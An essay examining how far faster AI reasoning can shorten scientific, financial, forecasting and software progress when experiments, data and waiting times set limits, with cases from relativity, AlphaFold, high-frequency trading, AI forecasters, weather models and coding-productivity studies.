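Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But they expect much shorter waits than people assume, because "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results". They suggest several ways to make the trade:

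- Existing data may already contain the answer.
- There may be a faster test that is just as reliable.
- Many quick but unreliable tests, run in parallel, can replace a slow and reliable one.
- One complicated experiment can answer several questions, if the thinker can disentangle the results.
- A design can work whichever theory is true, so nobody has to find out first.

In the formula n(d + t), old data and all-purpose designs reduce n, the number of experiments. Faster or parallel tests reduce d, the days spent waiting for results. Combining several questions in one experiment reduces n but makes the results harder to interpret, which increases t, the time spent thinking. That trade-off is worthwhile for an AI system that thinks quickly.

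Experimenters already use some of these methods and know their limits. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, provided their errors are independent. But if all the tests use cells in a dish, which have no immune system around them, they can all be wrong for the same reason. When measurements share a fifth of the variance in their errors, averaging a million of them is no better than averaging five independent ones. In a combined experiment, which changes several ingredients at once, eight runs of a chemical process can measure the effects of seven ingredients as precisely as 32 runs that change one at a time, but only if the ingredients don't influence each other's effects.

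### General relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of May 1919, when they photographed stars near the sun and found that the sun's gravity bent the starlight about as much as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares think the wait for this test held nobody back. They argue that careful thinkers could already tell Einstein was right because his theory accounted for a known, slight deviation of Mercury's orbit from Newton's laws.

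Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait at eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. Eight years is right only if you count from his first prediction, in 1911, which was half the correct value. He corrected that prediction by developing the theory further, before anyone had managed to test it. This history supports their argument better than their own version does, because Einstein found by reasoning a mistake that an eclipse would otherwise have had to reveal.

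Mercury's orbit is a less convincing example of old data settling a question. In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by assuming an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to where he predicted. In 1859, he explained Mercury's orbit the same way, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet that doesn't exist. His reasoning was much the same both times, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out that it was right about Neptune and wrong about Mercury. Leslie reports the AI researcher Tom Zahavy's view that many breakthroughs came from convictions, such as Kepler's belief in the centrality of the sun, rather than from the available data. But Kepler was just as convinced of the false idea that the planets' spheres fit around the five regular solids.

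Yudkowsky went much further in a short story, writing that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied that deductions need suitable observations. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly attract each other, because a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than their own gravity does. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball and a specially built balance, shielded from draughts, to measure such a force. titotal admits that no real AI would have so little data. Still, Einstein didn't need new experiments largely because astronomers had been measuring the planets for centuries.

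Relativity also provides an example of a design that works whichever theory is right. An early GPS test satellite in 1977 carried a single clock with a relativistic correction that engineers could switch on from the ground, not two clocks, one with the correction and one without, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The engineers ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained about 38 microseconds a day, close to the predicted value, and then switched the correction on. The design spared them a second launch, but they still had to measure to choose between the theories. It also helped that one satellite could accommodate both options, whereas a chemist with ten guesses about what causes a disease can't usually design one pill to cover them all.

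### Better tools and overlooked clues

Yudkowsky and Soares's other historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read out human DNA. By their account, planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. They use the project to illustrate what intelligent people achieve when they keep working on bottlenecks.

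The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15, a modest gain, though the plan already assumed that sequencing would get cheaper. More importantly, researchers learned to read DNA faster but did not deduce the genome. The project therefore supports the claim that ingenuity can shorten experiments, but not that it can replace them.

Amodei's hopes for biology rest mostly on such tools. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are often new ways to measure or alter living things, and he thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make them ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. *Think Twice* gives the older example of the hot-air balloon,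 which first flew in 1783 although the Romans had the materials to build one.

Understanding CRISPR took both reasoning from existing data and new experiments. In the early 2000s, the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared CRISPR sequences with virus sequences in databases and worked out that CRISPR was part of an immune system. But laboratories then had to show that bacteria use it against viruses, and they did not demonstrate until 2012 that one of its enzymes could cut DNA at a chosen place.

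### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2 is probably the best example so far of computation replacing experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding one shape in the laboratory can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more. By July 2022, Google DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. In Hill and Stein's sample, laboratories deposited roughly 8,500 structures a year. At that rate, they would have needed over 20,000 years to produce as many.

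Kelly dismissed a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders new proteins by email and soon has working nanotechnology. The folding step, at least for natural proteins, now looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2008. But AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of laboratory work. Since the 1970s, biologists had determined the structures of about 130,000 different proteins, which at $100,000 each comes to $13 billion. They had also sequenced hundreds of millions of proteins from many species. Comparing related sequences reveals which amino acids tend to change together, and these are often close together in the folded protein.

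The field also had a regular blind test of its predictions. Every two years since 1994, teams in a competition called CASP have predicted structures that laboratories had determined but not yet released. The assessors treated a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to experimental accuracy. Winning teams rarely averaged above 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020. Few questions in biology have both a large archive of correct answers and a regular blind test.

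Hill and Stein found that the rate of new experimental structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's first predictions came out in July 2021. They acknowledge that habit may be part of the reason, because structural biologists have spent years learning experimental methods. But the predictions also have limitations. A comparison they cite found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are in meaningfully wrong positions. AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a drug attached.

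Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to make experiments easier. When they interpret X-ray data, they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. By early 2024, they used an AlphaFold prediction instead in more than half of the cases where no such structure existed. Researchers at ISTA, an Austrian research institute, and their collaborators now also use experimental data to guide AlphaFold.

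Other studies find larger effects. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold 2 predicts with confidence. They estimate that confident prediction of the whole structure raised the number of experimental structures per protein by 41%, and follow-up work on proteins already in the archive by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and new kinds of fold became less common. This could matter for later AI systems, which will learn from what laboratories produce now.

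Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), of the Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45% to 49% more structures, and more unusual ones. Google DeepMind (2025), which supported the study, reports this as an increase of over 40% in novel structures. But the result is an association, and productive laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner. Hill and Stein found that the field's total output stayed flat, so AlphaFold 2 is unlikely to have raised it by anything like 40%.

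AlphaFold's effect on other research is clearer. Hill and Stein estimate that basic research on proteins without an earlier structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Andrea Pauli's group, for example, used AlphaFold to predict that three sperm proteins join to recognise a protein on zebrafish eggs, and then confirmed it in the laboratory. Hill and Stein found no matching rise in early drug research within three years, although their data are noisy and drug companies keep much of this work private.

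### Robots trained in simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that AI systems can learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. Developers run thousands of simulated robots in parallel, faster than real time, and vary properties such as friction and weight between them. The control program has to work across the whole range, so it can work on the real robot even if nobody has measured that robot's friction exactly.

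Training in simulation works well for walking robots because engineers understand the mechanics and can try the result on a real robot within minutes. Simulators are less reliable where the physics is harder to model. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that a drone trained in simulation had beaten human champions at racing, but they had first used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors.

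Kelly anticipated simulations and objected that people would still have to check them against the real thing, at its own speed. This objection is serious for a simulation of human ageing, which could take decades to check, but it has little force for a simulation of a walking robot.

### What reasoning cannot supply

Kelly concludes that without experiments an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". He claims that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. As a general rule this is too strong, since Mojica learned something important from a database. But Amodei's narrower point about particle physics, that more intelligence doesn't help when the data to choose between theories are missing, is hard to get around. Bayes' rule for comparing two theories, A and B, shows why:

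odds of A over B after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The last fraction compares how probable the results are under each theory. If A and B predict the same result for every experiment anyone has run, the fraction equals one and the data don't change the odds. A better physicist might find a contradiction in A, or think of a cheap experiment for which the theories predict different results, but somebody would still have to run that experiment.

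Chaotic systems limit reasoning in another way. In the three-body problem, where three objects move under each other's gravity, small errors in the starting positions generally grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring the positions a thousand times as precisely extends a useful prediction by only ten days, and a million times as precisely by twenty. More computing power doesn't help once measurement error dominates. Corrections along the way can sometimes replace prediction, as when navigators adjust a spacecraft's course, but they require new observations.

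In biology, the data often exist but don't isolate the effect of interest. Amodei, who used to measure proteins in cells, recalls that it was sometimes unclear from such data which type of cell, or which part of the cell, a protein came from. Later analysis can't reliably recover what the instrument didn't record. This is probably one reason why AI-discovered drugs still fail in phase II about as often as other drugs. Amodei argues that AI should act as a biologist who runs experiments and invents better instruments, and not just analyse existing data.

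### How fast could the limits give way?

On that assumption, Amodei expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century's progress into one year. He thinks researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign hardware some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He also expects self-improving AI to change this less than people imagine, because other factors would soon limit progress.

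Some readers of his essay reply that he underestimates how capable AI could become. They argue that if it kept improving well past the best human scientists, it could put more intellectual effort into a single bottleneck than civilisation has put into any subject so far. They doubt anyone could be confident that so much effort would fail to find a way around the bottleneck. One of them suggests that capable robots alone might speed up experiments tenfold.

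Amodei's critics are right that nobody has shown where the minimum lies, but nobody has shown that the shortcuts exist either, and a large effort to find one can fail. Extra effort looks most promising where the delay comes from how people organise the work, as most of it seems to have in OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein project. It looks least promising where the evidence does not exist yet, such as evidence of a drug's effects after ten years of use. Amodei may therefore be too cautious about how much laboratory work can speed up, but his critics give little reason to expect quick answers about long-term effects on people.

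### When can a project skip an experiment?

Whether reasoning can replace a particular experiment depends partly on whether existing data already determine the answer, whether people have checked a simulator against reality, and how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

| Problem | Do existing data settle it? | Is there a trustworthy simulator? | What does a wrong guess cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
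| Default shape of a typical protein | Often | Yes, AlphaFold | Little, if a laboratory checks it later |
| How a robot should walk | Mostly | Yes | A fall |
| Which new theory of particles is true | No | No, each theory implies a different one | Perhaps years of work on the wrong accelerator |
| Whether a new drug helps patients | Rarely | No | Harm to patients |

The cost of a wrong guess can be weighed against the cost of a test. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of testing it, including the delay. Skipping the test makes sense when

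(1 − p) × L < c

Suppose a team is 90% sure of a guess, and a mistake would set it back 100 days. Skipping the test then delays the team by ten days on average, so a 30-day test isn't worth running. If a mistake would set the team back 1,000 days, the average delay is 100 days, and the test is worth running. Better reasoning raises the probability that the guess is right, but the team also needs some evidence that its confidence is justified, usually a record of earlier predictions that somebody checked.

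Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people already plan more carefully when mistakes are harder to fix. Programmers release software that half works and then repair it, while the builders of space probes think everything through in advance because they can't bring a probe back. But they also test extensively on the ground, and the physics they rely on is well understood. Even so, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thrust data in imperial units and another expected metric units, a mistake that more thorough testing might have caught.

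Better reasoning can also lower c by making experiments easier to design and interpret. A team may then sensibly run more of them, which could be partly why structural biologists stayed so busy after AlphaFold.

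## What does speed earn in markets and forecasting?

Stock traders read, judge and decide, and an exchange's computers carry out each decision almost at once. Since they don't have to wait for cells to grow or a factory to be built, speed should pay more directly in markets than almost anywhere else. Faster traders do make money from their speed, but much of it comes from slower traders. Forecasters also work mainly with information. An AI system can give them a forecast within minutes, but they have to wait for the event to find out how good it was.

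### A race on an exchange

High-frequency trading firms use computers to send and cancel orders within millionths of a second. Some of their profit comes from races to trade at prices that have just gone out of date. Suppose one firm is offering shares at $500.02 each in a New York fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

1. In Chicago, the price of futures on the same index jumps. The fund's shares are now worth $500.10.
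2. The firm's offer of $500.02 is still on the exchange in New York. Traders call such an offer a stale quote.
3. The firm sends a message to cancel the offer while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price.
4. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a rival's order comes first, the rival gains eight cents a share and the firm loses eight cents. If the cancellation comes first, nobody profits.

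If ten equally fast firms race, the one with the stale quote cancels it in time in only one race in ten on average. To cover its losses in the other races, it has to offer everyone slightly worse prices.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) used data from 2005 to 2011 to estimate that this trade between Chicago and New York was worth about $75 million a year. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and only seven in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. Faster trading didn't eliminate the profit because each price jump still created a stale quote for somebody to take.

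That study covered one trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured such races across a whole market in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, using the London Stock Exchange's message records. These include the orders and cancellations that failed, whereas ordinary market data show only the winner of a race. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest British companies. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same quote at almost the same moment and at least one succeeded and one failed.

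Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the average share of the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies listed in London. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but the total came to about £60 million a year in Britain. The researchers extrapolated to share trading worldwide and estimated $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This estimate is rough because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London's.

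### When everyone gets faster

The races add about half a basis point (0.005%) to the cost of other trades, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. A household would barely notice that, but large investors would. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut trading costs by 17%.

The advantage in these races is relative. A firm that gets ten microseconds faster wins more often, but if all its rivals do the same, the firms share the same prize as before and have all paid for new equipment. Society gains almost nothing when a New York price reflects news from Chicago a few microseconds sooner, since no company would change its investment plans over so short a time. Faster drug discovery could bring an absolute advantage, because if every laboratory found drug candidates twice as fast, patients could benefit even though no laboratory had overtaken another.

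Aquilina and colleagues note that trading became clearly cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors, though most of that gain seems to have come in the early years. Later increases in speed have mainly affected who wins the races to trade first.

Trading firms can't send signals between Chicago and New York much faster than they already do, because the signals travel at close to the speed of light. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic cable between the two cities that reportedly cost $300 million and cut a signal's round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links had cut it to about 8.1. Light travelling in a straight line needs about 7.9 milliseconds, so even a perfect link would be only about 3% faster. Firms now try to reduce delays inside their own computers and to place those computers closer to the exchange's.

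To end the speed race, Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them together at intervals, for example every tenth of a second. A firm that is ten microseconds faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news arrived in the last ten microseconds of an interval, which happens once in 10,000 times. Several firms would usually try to trade on a stale quote in the same batch and have to outbid one another, so most of the gain would go to the seller.

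### The flash crash

Machines that trade faster than people can follow can also do damage before anyone can intervene. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. According to a joint report by two US regulators, a mutual fund company began selling futures worth about $4.1 billion at 2:32 p.m. Its program was set to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

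High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts the fund was selling and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, although an earlier order of similar size had taken over five hours. With few other buyers left, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch but added only about 200 to their holdings.

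At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because trading firms had withdrawn. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Another suspected cause of the crash, besides the fund's order, was the activity of Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing fake orders. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed.

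The five-second pause was too short for a person to work out what was happening, but it was at least 500,000 times as long as the usual winning margin in a London trading race. It interrupted the feedback loop between trading volume and selling, and gave other firms' orders time to arrive.

Regulators have since added longer pauses that also give people time to think. Trading in a large American company's shares stops for five minutes if their price stays at the edge of a band, usually 5% either side of its recent average, for 15 seconds. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

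Trading pauses are an institutional delay that people chose because the machines were too fast. They can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder to value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argue that the batch auctions they propose would make small flash crashes less likely.

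### Language models as traders

Large language models are far too slow for these races. OpenAI claims that its fastest version of GPT-5.6 Sol generates 750 tokens per second. At that speed, one token takes 1.3 milliseconds, more than 100 times the typical winning margin in London. A language model could still have an advantage with news that takes people minutes or hours to interpret, such as a court ruling or a long company filing.

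Many researchers have reported that language models beat the market in backtests, in which a program trades through a past period as if it were happening now. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, shows how a small timing error can create such a result. He tested a simple rule that buys a share after good news about a company's earnings or outlook and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to share prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so the rule was trading on news that had not been published yet. When he made it trade at the first market opening after publication, it lost 0.067% per trade.

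A model may also remember the period. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, no data and asked it how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses were much less accurate for the months after its training data ended.

Wang then ran six models through a rising market, a falling one and a crash, with each headline hidden until its publication time. None of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant "alpha", the part of a return that general market movements and investment style don't explain. The models bought the shares with the most positive news, but two of them earned just as much when tested without any headlines. Wang could detect no profitable price movement remaining an hour after publication.

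These results are weak evidence about the value of reacting within minutes, because the models traded only once every five trading days. Wang also used small and mid-sized models, and the strongest ones might do better. But *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to distrust the more favourable studies. None of the 18 studies it reviewed fully documented that its model had no access to future information, either from its inputs or from its training. Of the ten studies with real prices and complete dates, eight had tested for less than a year.

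Models can't know the outcome of a live test in advance, but nobody can repeat the test. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 models on live data over 50 days, according to Wang. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested live trading in shares and cryptocurrencies and found that results depended more on the design of the program around a model than on the model itself. Wang found that two runs of the same model differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points by chance, so a few weeks of live trading can't show which model is best.

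The most striking live profits come from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. A competitor, FutureSearch, started with $100,000 and gained 6% between June and September. The first result is less representative than the second, because people hear about the best returns among a great many bettors.

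These profits also come largely at other traders' expense, since one bettor's gain on a prediction market is another's loss. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, says that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy AI forecasts. He expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for small investors without them. Hedge funds will presumably also earn less from these forecasts once most of the money follows similar ones.

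### A forecast in ten minutes

A forecast can be useful without beating a competitor's. If a city learns sooner that a flood is likely, all its residents can benefit. Forecasts from a team of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen estimates that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour.

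AI systems can use that speed to do more research. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Successful entrants in a competition for AI forecasters made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with seven for the others, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus. The extra research may have helped, but entrants who paid for it may also have been more careful in other ways.

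Finding out whether a forecast was good takes much longer than making it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Nobody will know the outcome for 14 years. Even then, judging the system's skill would take many such forecasts, because events that a good forecaster gives a 7% chance still happen about one time in 14.

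Using more questions allows more forecasts to be scored in the same time, but each question still takes as long to resolve as the event it covers. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a new system its final ranking only after 50 days, 7,200 times FutureSearch's ten minutes. A preliminary ranking, based on questions that resolve sooner, takes about ten days.

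Developers try to avoid this wait by testing AI systems on past events. They give a system only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, change the instructions and repeat the test as often as they like. A person couldn't repeat the test this way because they would remember the outcome. But the method works only if the outcome isn't in the system's training data, and *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models failed to ignore what they had learned in training when told to. Each newer model's training data also covers more of the past, which leaves fewer questions for testing.

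### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

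Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams that update often. It also notes that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had produced forecasts almost identical to the market prices it could see. The company has an interest in the outcome, but both points are fair. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that by August none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market prices. This doesn't show that people are better.

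On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, though the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The contest gave the most points to whoever stayed closest to the right answer for longest, which probably favours a program that can update every forecast as soon as news arrives.

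Metaculus also more directly compares a team of its best human forecasters, the Pros, with a team of the best AI programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero would mean a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
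| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to rule out chance, although individual Pros took the first four places. These results suggest that the best AI systems are about as good as the best people at answering clearly worded questions that resolve within months, and they work much faster.

There is less evidence for other kinds of question. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. AI forecasters are also too new for anyone to have checked their predictions over several years.

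Skill can make up for some of the wait. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Nobody knows how much further ahead people could forecast politics, but meteorologists have a much better idea of the limit for weather.

### Weather forecasts

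A conventional weather forecast starts with measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. A computer combines them with its previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, then uses the laws of physics to calculate, in small time steps, how it will change over the coming days. An AI weather model replaces that last calculation. It learns from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere typically changes over a few hours, and developers run it repeatedly to forecast further ahead.

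AI models can forecast the weather much faster than physics-based models. Google says that WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, takes less than a minute on a single chip to produce a forecast that would take a physics-based model hours on a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose conventional forecasts are among the best in the world, began running its own AI model alongside them in February 2025. In July 2025 it added a version that produces many possible forecasts at once. The centre says this version runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based equivalent, uses about a thousandth of the energy and is up to 20% more accurate on many measures. But it divides the atmosphere into larger squares, about 31 km across instead of 9 km, so it shows less local detail.

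AI models learned to forecast weather faster than they learned to forecast politics, partly because weather forecasts can be checked against so much data. New measurements arrive every day from thousands of places, and the archive covers decades. Here, too, the benefit is absolute, because one country's accurate storm warning doesn't make another's less useful.

However, forecasts don't reach users ten times sooner. ECMWF's conventional ten-day forecast from midnight conditions has typically been ready at about seven in the morning, and running the forecast model takes only a little over an hour of those seven hours. Most of the rest is spent waiting for measurements and estimating the current state of the atmosphere, and the centre's AI models also depend on these steps. By Amdahl's law, even an instant AI model would make the whole process only about 1.2 times as fast. The extra speed is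 more useful for running hundreds of forecasts from slightly different starting points, which shows how likely a storm is to change course.

Chaos limits how far ahead any model can forecast the weather. According to Hindustan Times, forecasts become random after about 15 days. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from simulations that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting data to a tenth would extend useful forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. That corresponds to errors doubling about every day and a half.

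In 2025, an experiment with GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, raised new questions about how far ahead weather can be forecast. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington adjusted the model's starting conditions until its forecasts matched what had happened. With the best starting conditions, its forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. But the researchers could find those conditions only because they already knew the outcome. Other researchers have found that a similar AI model doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so GraphCast may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. To predict future weather this way, forecasters would need much better measurements of current conditions, and new satellites take years to build.

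## How much faster do software and mathematics advance when AI writes them?

Software and mathematics should gain about as much from faster thinking as any field can. Programmers can test new code within minutes and mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it is written, while forecasters have to wait for the event. In software, however, most of the measured gain has been lost between writing the code and delivering it to users. Mathematics may do better because a computer can do much of the checking.

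### From idea to user

A change to a program goes through six stages. Someone specifies what the program should do, writes the code, tests it, has a colleague review it, and releases it. Users then have to adopt it. Developers on GitHub, a website for working on programs together, record their work in small bundles called commits. When a change is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review it and merge it into the main program. A release is a version of the program packaged for users.

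Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on their own. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations.

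| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers also looked at four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not. A growing share of new apps has hardly any users.

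The number of lines means little, because an agent can write ten lines where one would do. The number of releases may understate the gain, because a release can contain one repair or fifty new features. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Still, the gain shrinks at every step, and these problems probably don't explain all of that.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. In Jones's notation that is θ = −3, a much tighter bottleneck than the −1 he mostly uses. Suppose a stage depends equally on incoming code and on human effort, and the effort stays the same. Then

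output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

If the supply of code becomes unlimited, the first term vanishes and output rises to only 1.26 times its old level. At θ = −1, output would double.

### More changes, less review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

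AI probably doesn't account for all of that. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, their preferred estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two other statistical methods put the average effect at 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The gain was much larger in newer parts of the code (44%) than in parts from before 2022 (12%, which could be chance).

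The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. AI did much of the reviewing instead, covering about 84% of pull requests by the end. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

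AI-written pull requests also took about 22% longer from first commit to final decision than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company's throughput had risen, but the latency of each change got worse, much as wafers wait longer in a chip factory that runs close to full capacity.

Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, although the share they merged fell from 91% to 85%. The undo rate is only partial evidence of quality, because people undo a change when they notice a fault, and some faults take years to surface.

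*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, reports that pull requests from AI agents merge slightly faster on average than those from people, perhaps because agents get smaller and clearer tasks. Skipped reviews may also explain the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in the open-source projects it covers, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

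### Why the effect is hard to measure

Experiments could settle how much AI speeds up the writing itself, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025 the research organisation METR let 16 experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

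METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new developers, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem.

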